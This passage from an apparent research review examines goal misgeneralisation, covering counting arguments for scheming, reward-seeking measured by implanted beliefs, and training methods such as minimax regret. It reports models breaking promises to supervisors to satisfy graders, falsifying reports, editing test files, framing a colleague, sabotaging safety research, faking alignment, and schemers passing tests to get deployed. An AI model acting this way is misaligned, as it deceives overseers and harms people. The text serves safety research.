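A shortfall doesn't have to come from a different goal, though. Suppose that after training, 5 per cent of CoinRun levels put the coin on the ledge. The network that best fits the training data always runs to the end, so it misses 5 per cent of the coins. The best network of the same size would miss 1 per cent, because it can't make out every coin. The trained network misses 7 per cent, because it falls into a pit in a further 2 per cent of levels. The approximation error is therefore 0.01, the estimation error is 0.04 (0.05 − 0.01) and the optimisation error is 0.02 (0.07 − 0.05). Only the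 estimation error has anything to do with what the agent pursues. We wouldn't assign an agent a different utility because it fell into a pit on its way to the coin.

Maier and colleagues reply that small discrepancies can become dangerous under strong optimisation. They appeal to *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimise for it. They cite mathematical results in which optimising a proxy past some point makes the true outcome worse, and they argue that nobody can locate this point in advance. That is a reason for caution, but the results apply when a system is optimising the wrong thing, and showing that an agent is doing so requires evidence about its goal beyond the shortfall itself.

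Imperfect training can also help the intended goal when the reward is flawed. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that motivations earning less than the maximum reward may keep considerable influence, because developers are unlikely to train systems until their behaviour is fully optimal.

### Counting goals

If agents with different goals score equally well, one might try to judge which kind of goal training will produce by counting the possibilities. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers this argument for expecting *schemers*, agents that do well in training in order to gain power for some further goal. Very many long-term goals would give an agent a reason to scheme, while few goals are exactly what the developers want. If training selects more or less at random among agents that score well, it will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith takes the number of possible schemers only as a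 loose reason to give scheming substantial weight, and doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject even this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. A network that has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs could label ten new photographs in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, all consistent with a perfect record in training. If all were equally likely, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Trained networks do far better than that, so training evidently doesn't make every function that fits the data equally likely. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate slot that training fills with one goal or another.

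The example shows that counting every function equally doesn't work. A better count would weight each function by how easily training finds it. For instance, we could give a goal that takes $k$ bits to specify a weight of $2^{-k}$. Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits and each rival takes 25. If there are $2^{10}$ rivals, their combined weight is $2^{-15}$, so the intended goal is 32 times as likely as all of them together. If there are $2^{20}$ rivals, about a million, their combined weight is $2^{-5}$, so together they are 32 times as likely as the intended goal.

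The number of rival goals can matter, but only alongside an estimate of how hard each is to learn, and nobody has such estimates for a large network. The theory that Elliott and colleagues use does give a principled count, since $\lambda$ reflects how many parameter settings produce nearly the same performance, but they measured $\lambda$ for policies in a small grid. Counting arguments therefore show that we can't dismiss scheming, but they don't support a particular probability of it. The same criticism applies to Maier and colleagues' argument that far more predictors fit a finite sample than are truly optimal, although they accept that a network generalises correctly if its biases suit the world.

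A more hopeful argument is that a capable language model has already learned from human writing what people mean by a correct program or an honest answer. To give the model the intended goal, training only has to connect this concept to the model's choices. That might take very little change, whereas an arbitrary goal would have to be built from scratch. Mallen and Shlegeris list this among the reasons the intended goal could have a high prior, especially if developers describe it to the model in writing.

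But the model has also learned what graders accept, how test suites work and what makes people approve of an answer. Training could connect any of these to its choices just as easily. The argument gives us good reason not to expect a goal picked at random from all possible ones, but much less reason to expect the intended goal over similar goals, such as winning the grader's approval, which score higher when the reward is flawed.

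### Comparing the candidates

Mallen and Shlegeris compare motivations by drawing a causal graph of training. Actions lead to reward, and reward leads to *selection*, meaning that the motivation keeps its influence when developers deploy the system. They identify three kinds of motivation that can be maximally fit in this graph. *Fitness-seekers*, including reward-seekers, want selection itself or something that closely causes it. Schemers want something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power. The third kind is a mixture of narrower drives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

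| Motivation | How it scores well | What else favours it | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Developers design the reward to match it | The model may already have the concept | Flaws in the reward |
| Reward-seeking | It aims directly at the score | One motivation serves for every task | Developers' tests for it |
| Scheming | A high score helps it gain influence later | Many different goals lead to it | Extra reasoning, and mistakes about when it is safe to act |
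| Mixture of narrow drives | Each drive earns reward in its own situations | Quick and reliable on familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |

These motivations lead to different behaviour after training. Mallen and Shlegeris think reward-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following whatever incentives they face, which would make them easier to control. Schemers will tend to seek power, because it helps with almost any long-term goal. A model with a mixture of drives might behave much as it did in training or very differently, depending on the drives.

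Developers also select among systems by testing them and retraining or discarding the ones that behave badly. For example, they can offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful and make sure it believes the offer. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. The test therefore removes reward-seekers but leaves competent schemers, so developers who rely on it could end up with the more dangerous kind of agent.

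Training may also change an agent's beliefs when developers think it is changing the agent's goal. Suppose a coding agent wants to do what its developers want, and loses reward for refusing to write a program that just prints the answer a wrong test expects. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training might make the agent believe that the developers want such programs, rather than make it care about passing tests. The agent would behave the same way in training in both cases, but only the agent with the false belief would stop writing such programs if the developers convinced it that they didn't want them.

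### How capability changes the balance

A goal's simplicity should matter less in more capable systems when pursuing a proxy reduces reward, because larger networks can represent more complex goals and longer training gives them time to learn those goals. Simplicity matters just as much for proxies that don't reduce reward in training. Optimisation and approximation errors also tend to shrink as developers use more computation and larger networks. More data reduces estimation error too, but not for situations missing from the data.

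A skilled planner has less need for a built-in drive to gather resources, since it can work out when it needs them. Means are then less likely to become goals in their own right. Resource gathering may not become rarer, though, because a capable agent with a long-term goal will often seek resources as a means to that goal.

Reward-seeking probably becomes more likely as systems become more capable, because a system can gain from it only by working out what its grader will reward, and developers tend to train more capable systems on more varied tasks. Turner's argument becomes somewhat weaker for the same reasons. The effect of understanding one's own training grows the most with capability, since a system must be able to represent its training to act on that understanding, and a very capable one could score well with almost any long-term goal. The hopeful argument from existing concepts also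 becomes stronger, but a model that understands its developers' intentions better usually understands its graders better too.

If this is right, good behaviour in today's systems is weak evidence about the goals of later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most language models of that time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

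Very capable agents may also think about their own goals and revise them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post on the same model, identifies the effect of reflection and deliberation as the model's most important omission. An agent that notices a conflict between two of its drives might resolve it in a way that no reward favoured, and we couldn't predict which drive it would keep from their fitness or their prior.

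## What experiments have found about learned goals

Researchers test which goal an agent has learned by putting it in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. An agent that scores badly may be pursuing a different utility, but it may also have a false belief about the situation or lack the skill to do well there. An experiment is evidence about internal utility only to the extent that it rules out the other two explanations.

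### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on randomly generated levels of simple video games, so that the agents couldn't rely on memorised routes. When they moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran past it but still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its competence.

They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Even the agents that had never seen a coin out of place weren't completely indifferent to it, since they collected it more often than they would have by accident if it had been invisible.

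In an ordinary level, an agent that wants to move right behaves the same as one that wants to reach the end wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The training algorithm also produces a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic's ratings therefore suggested a goal, reaching the wall, that the agent didn't pursue.

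The experiment doesn't show whether the agent could recognise a coin in the middle of a level. Researchers could test this by training a probe to locate such coins from the network's activations. If the probe succeeded, poor perception would be a less likely explanation for the agent's behaviour.

In a second game, a mouse learned to run through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mice did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few misplaced coins in training had greatly weakened the agent's reliance on a proxy.

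Another mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training made either choice wrong, so we can call this a misgeneralised goal only if the developers meant it to look for lines.

The last game rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It might have come to value keys for their own sake, or it might have wanted chests and wrongly expected keys to run out. Starting the agent with more keys than chests could separate these explanations, because an agent that collected keys only because it expected a shortage would then go straight to the chests. The agent did occasionally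 act as if it had a false belief, spending the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

Incompetence is easier to exclude. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used a similar game with at most three reachable chests in the test mazes, and counted the keys the agent was carrying. An agent with more than three keys was competently collecting keys it couldn't use. Langosco and colleagues proposed a more general test, which uses an agent's path to estimate whether it was heading for some goal or following some arbitrary rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 99.99 per cent that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck. But the test can't exclude a false belief, because an agent that wrongly believes the goal is still in its old place would walk the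 same path as one that wants to be in that place.

### An agent that follows its partner

Shah and colleagues found a failure in an environment that was not designed to produce one. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere, lost reward for visiting a wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. In training, an expert partner often showed it the correct order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this partner, was penalised repeatedly, and did much worse than an agent moving at random.

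The agent navigated well even while following a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, so its failure wasn't due to incompetence. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, as an incompetent agent would in this game. But the agent may have wanted to follow its partner, or it may have wanted to visit the spheres in the correct order and trusted the partner too much. The penalties were evidence against the partner, though the agent had never needed to use such evidence against a partner in training. A better test would let the agent learn the correct order from an expert before introducing the bad partner. An agent that wanted to follow the correct order would then already know it and could ignore the bad partner.

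In another of their experiments, the learned goal was a matter of degree. An agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, but fewer than if it had always preferred shields to apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which sometimes continued after the monsters were gone, did not have this problem.

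A language model made a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values and then gave the answer. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It could do the sum and answered correctly once the user replied, so it seems to have learned to ask at least one question before answering.

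Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples prove that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Predicting goals from the training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* is more systematic. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal throughout, and others were trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then offered 108 agents every pair from a set of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had pursued. They recorded which object each agent reached first across 100 episodes.

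The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though the rewards had placed no constraint on most of them. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object $X$ a score $v_X$ and assumed that the agent picks object $A$ over object $B$ with probability $\sigma(v_A - v_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the others. So, in the as-if sense, these agents had a utility outside training that nobody had specified.

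Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature less.

Brown and Young built a simple model that reproduces these effects. Let the vector $\phi$ list the features of an object, and let its value be $v = \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}$. The ten numbers in $\mathbf{w}$ change during training, and the matrix $S$ records how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If there are no distracting objects, training until the values settle changes $\mathbf{w}$ to

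$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi,$$

where $\phi$ now describes the training goal and $\tau^{-1}$ is the value at which its learning stops.

Suppose that learning stops at a value of 5 and that shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross then gives "red" a value of 1 and "cross" a value of 4. If the second goal is a red ring, it starts with a value of 1 because it is red, so it needs only 4 more, of which 0.8 goes to "red" and 3.2 to "ring". The red ring is now worth 5, but the red cross is worth 5.8. Given both, the agent would choose the red cross about 69 per cent of the time, even though it learned to pursue the ring more recently. Without the first stage, "ring" would have gained a value of 4.

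Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two stages. Its predictions were good, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one kind of network and one type of task, and trained each agent only once.

An agent that goes to a blue cross after training on red ones may value crosses, or it may wrongly believe that this cross will bring a reward. The distinction makes no difference for these agents, because they can't observe their rewards and so could never correct the belief. It matters for language models, which can read and reason about what earns a reward.

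### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing models' beliefs about the grader. Similarly, in the simulated clinic, an observer who controlled an agent's beliefs could work out its utility from its choices.

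They fine-tuned a model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. Half of these described a grader that rewards one style of Python code, for example building a list in a single expression. The other half described users, or OpenAI's leadership, who prefer the opposite style, writing out a loop. A second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. Let $p$ be the share of the first copy's programs that build lists in a single expression, and $q$ the same share for the second copy. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the gap

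$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The documents have to describe both parties because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that the others agreed with it. A model that had the goal of pleasing its users might then have adopted the grader's style for their sake. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so they give the models no behaviour to imitate.

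To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership, and tried to recover these goals. The gaps pointed to the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attributed this to weak training, since the original model had already favoured the grader. A change in the gap during training is better evidence than its size at any one time, because flaws in the documents affect every version of a model.

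They then tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to anything in the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

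One experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

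| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any of these documents as it did in the first column. We would expect this from a model that already assumed its grader cared only about finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

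The late version was able to either keep or break its promise, so incompetence can't explain these results. A false belief about what the developers wanted is also an unlikely explanation, at least in some cases. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and concluded that the honest course was to report that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that the grader would be running tests, made the promise and broke it.

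Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking. In another, the model remembered which quotation marks the grader preferred but not that the leadership preferred the other kind. In such cases, the model may be following the grader's preference only because it's the one it remembers. Researchers could check for this by comparing only runs in which the model recalls both preferences. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. To tell these apart, researchers would have to convince the model that the grader's verdict no longer had any consequences.

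The same method gave further evidence from models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on one style feature from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than that one trick.

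### When cheating spreads

Rewarding a model for cheating may also affect behaviour unrelated to graders. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks where cheating worked. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models learned to cheat and went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

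MacDiarmid and colleagues trained other models with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable. These models also cheated, but they didn't develop the wider misbehaviour seen in the first group, even though both groups had been rewarded for cheating. What a model learns from being rewarded for an action therefore depends partly on how it interprets the action at the time, and we can't determine this from the reward function alone.

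Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In one of their checks for wider misbehaviour, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then frame someone. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose prompts had described cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

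The wider misbehaviour doesn't always appear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it in four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but the effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. The small model Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials after one run and 39 per cent after a second run with the same set-up. Its average rates of misbehaviour over six tests were 12.8 and 10 per cent, and those of the larger Olmo 32B were about 6 per cent. According to Jose and Stastny, this team also found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

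A model that invents evidence against a colleague is competent and knows the evidence is false, but its goal is still unclear. It may want the larger role, or it may have learned a general tendency to act like a villain. Researchers could test this by changing the scenario so that framing the colleague no longer benefits the model. A model that wanted influence would then lose its reason to do it, while one acting like a villain might do it anyway.

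In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, before applying reinforcement learning. The model came to defend this view in debates and to judge its own cheating more favourably. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misbehaviour scale, worse than the models that had never seen the documents. So a model can express a belief, and defend it when challenged, without the belief shaping later learning as expected.

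Højmark and colleagues implant beliefs by the same technique, so the beliefs in their experiments may be shallow too. This is less of a problem for the effects they found than it would have been for a null result, which could have meant either that the model was ignoring the grader or that it had never accepted the documents. The documents changed the rate at which the late version of o3 broke its promise by 78 percentage points, compared with only 16 for the early version. Later versions may absorb documents better, but Højmark and colleagues concluded that this couldn't account for the increase they saw in coding style.

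### Beliefs and plans inside a network

Reading an agent's beliefs directly would help to separate false beliefs from unusual goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a complete text map of a grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. They also trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations, as an estimate of its beliefs about the layout.

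The reconstructed maps were imprecise, with around 70 per cent of squares correct and the goal usually within two squares of its true position. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the right goal with a mistaken idea of where things were.

This result is promising, but the figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so a wrong move would sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all its moves, the model also matched the real maps somewhat better than the reconstructed ones. And when Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to shift the goal or the agent, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. So they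 haven't yet shown that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

The model's activations also contained traces of plans. Just before the model moved, a decoder could predict its next step from its activations 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model began to reason, the figure was 42 per cent, but the decoder predicted sequences of five or more steps better then than later. Reasoning seems to add information about the next step while losing information about the longer route.

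Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in a maze that contained a key but no door for the key to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistakes were moves towards the key. They suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The model might have valued the key itself, or it might have believed that the key would help it reach the goal. Asking it before each run to predict whether the key would help could show which.

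Some causal evidence comes from larger models. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easier to cheat in differently from harder ones, and that this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the model uses that representation. This is necessary for reward-seeking but doesn't prove it, since a model with another goal might also use information about its grader.

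It is hard to check whether a method has found a model's true goal when nobody knows that goal in advance. To help with this, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model with a planted goal in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model exploits known biases in the networks that score language models' answers, and conceals that it is doing so. Four teams had previously investigated a model of the same kind. Researchers can test their methods on these models, though a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

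### A sceptical reading

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that learned goals sometimes differ from the intended ones, but doubts that the differences are large enough to risk catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned in a sense, but not dangerous. To argue that AI agents will disempower humanity, one has to show that they will care far too little about the harm of doing so, or care about something else so much that it outweighs that harm. Thorstad argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation is nearly this severe, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

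Thorstad also expects capable systems to misgeneralise less, because they train on a much wider range of situations and understand what people want. The agent that hoarded keys had been trained only on its game. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it answered that this would be a poor strategy, because the game gives points for chests. When Thorstad told it to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

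Thorstad is right about the early experiments, and right that they don't support predictions of catastrophe. A coding model that breaks a promise in a test isn't close to disempowering anyone. The versions of o3 that broke promises had no safety training, so we can't assume that a publicly released model would behave the same way, but o3 is not a simple system.

GPT-4o's answers show that its world model includes what people want, but not what it would do if something else earned a higher score. The late version of o3 knew that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in at least one case it worked out what an honest model would do and then did the opposite. Jose and Stastny's results are another reason to be careful about relying on what a model says, since their model's stated views were a misleading guide to how it would turn out after further training.

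Understanding the intended goal makes some failures less likely. A model that knows what chests are for won't hoard keys out of ignorance. But the better a capable model understands what people want, the more plausible it is that its remaining failures come from a different utility rather than a false belief about the goal.

The argument from wider training has a similar limit. Langosco and colleagues' results support it for goals like running to the right, which earn less reward when the coin is moved. But a reward-seeker loses nothing when developers add new situations if it can work out what the grader will reward in each. The tendency to side with the grader increased in the one large training run where researchers have measured it over time.

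## Training conditions that could narrow the gap

An agent can score perfectly in training and still pursue a different utility from the one it was trained on if the training distributions don't separate the two and the developers don't know which of several equally capable agents their method will produce. For their result about honesty, Friedl and colleagues also assume that developers score only the agent's behaviour. Developers can try to make these assumptions false by choosing environments that separate the utilities, by using a training method whose biases they know, or by scoring what happens inside the network.

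### Average regret and worst-case regret

If the coin is on the ledge in 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always runs right has an average regret of 0.01, so it passes if the limit on average regret is 0.02. If the same limit applied to regret on the worst level, the agent would fail, because its regret there is 1.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove two theorems about this contrast. They call each possible environment a *level*. Let $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ over a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels, with its regret in each level measured against the best policy for that level. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average *return*, meaning total discounted reward, on one fixed distribution. The *minimax regret* rule, which Savage described in 1951, looks for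 the policy that has the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the levels:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a constant $C$. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. The fraction of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ after deployment.

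The theorem about ordinary training assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that $\alpha$ is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Under these assumptions, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In the coin game, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. If the coin is on the ledge in half of the levels after deployment, the agent misses half of the coins. Like Lemma 1, this theorem shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely.

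By the theorem about minimax regret, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution over the levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any distribution.

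The converse also holds, so the theorem nearly restates its premise. An agent that does well by the true goal in every level isn't sacrificing that goal to a proxy in any of them. The theorem is still useful because developers only have to find the levels in which the agent does worst, without guessing which proxies it might learn. If the worst regret they find can be up to $\delta$ below the true maximum, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

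Maximising the return in the worst level would not work as well as minimising regret. If some levels wall off the coin, every agent gets 0 there, so the worst return is 0 whatever the agent does elsewhere. Those levels cause no regret, because no policy could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that minimised their return. In most runs, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

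The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose some levels hide the coin behind one of two doors, and the agent has time to open only one. Every policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these levels. An agent could ignore plainly visible coins half the time without raising its worst-case regret, so the minimax rule no longer excludes this behavior. A refined rule could fix this by continuing to reduce regret in other levels once the worst case can't improve.

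### Searching for bad levels

Nobody can compute an agent's worst level in a large space, so practical methods search for levels where it does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with *domain randomisation*, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. *Prioritised level replay* samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains the agent on a stored set of those with the highest estimates. *ACCEL* also makes random edits to the stored levels and keeps the results if the agent does badly in them.

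To estimate regret, these methods need the best possible return in each level. One estimator approximated this with the highest return the agent had achieved there. Another, the "oracle", calculated the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only in small simulated worlds.

In one game, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. Under domain randomisation, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10 per cent of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods taught it to find the cheese when 1 per cent of levels did so, and some succeeded with a smaller share. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and domain randomisation succeeded when 1 per cent of levels separated the two. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three games tested, even when only one training level in 100,000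 distinguished the intended goal from the alternative. When its edits could also move the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even with no such levels in the original mixture.

Training for longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the game with the dish, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation were less effective at the lowest shares than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. However, regret-based methods take longer per step. In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes on one processor, compared with 40 for domain randomisation.

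Current methods don't always reach the minimax policy. In the third game, where the mouse uses keys to open chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimator did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in this game's distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance. The estimator therefore underestimated both the maximum return and the regret in those levels.

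An earlier method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent and comparing its score with the first agent's. The estimate is low whenever both agents do equally badly, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that PAIRED agents learned to collude. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, a problem that worsens as environments grow. Their estimator did better, especially in larger environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect progress in AI to help, since more capable systems should be better at finding levels in which an agent fails.

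Even with better estimates, minimax regret still requires that developers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there. If an engineer marks some code wrongly, an honest code checker would lose reward on that code, so a search for high regret would select it. Minimax regret brings the agent's behaviour closer to the objective utility, which helps only where the objective utility matches the intended goal. It also does not rule out a reward-seeker that earns the full reward in every level.

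### Many separate requirements

An average can also hide rare failures when developers combine everything they want into one score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose separate requirements, so developers can make getting the coin from the ledge its own requirement, even if the coin is rarely there in ordinary play.

Their test for the gap between training requirements and fresh ones could easily miss an agent that fails 1 per cent of the fresh ones. They also propose a stricter test, in which developers draw $n$ fresh requirements with $k$ cases each, and accept the system only if it stays within the threshold on every one. Suppose that they want to reject any system that violates more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$, and will tolerate a probability $\delta$ of wrongly accepting such a system. It is enough to take

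$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{\log 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 600 requirements with 35 cases each. If 1 per cent of requirements put the coin on the ledge, an agent that always runs right has a 0.2 per cent chance of passing. If 0.1 per cent of them do, the agent's chance is 55 per cent.

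A good system may fail this test by chance if its true loss is close to a threshold. The probability that an accepted system is bad depends on how many bad systems developers submit, so the 5 per cent does not measure it. If developers revise a system after it fails, or use the results to choose between systems, they need a fresh sample for the next test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that shifts its attention to unmet requirements. Each of $n$ training requirements has a weight $q_i$, and the weights start out equal. In each round, the developers train a model to minimise the weighted average loss. They then measure $v_i$, the model's loss on requirement $i$ minus the threshold, and update the weights:

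$$q_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_i\, e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta v_j}}.$$

Here $\eta$ controls the size of the update. Requirements that the model fails gain weight relative to those it meets, much as a regret-maximising adversary favours levels where the agent does badly. The finished system picks one of the trained models at random for each task.

With high probability, this system meets every training requirement on average over the random choice, though a single model may not. The proof assumes that some model could meet all the requirements with room to spare, and that training comes close to the lowest weighted loss in every round. If $\rho$ is the room left over after allowing for imperfect training, it is enough to run

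$$B \ge \frac{32\log\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}$$

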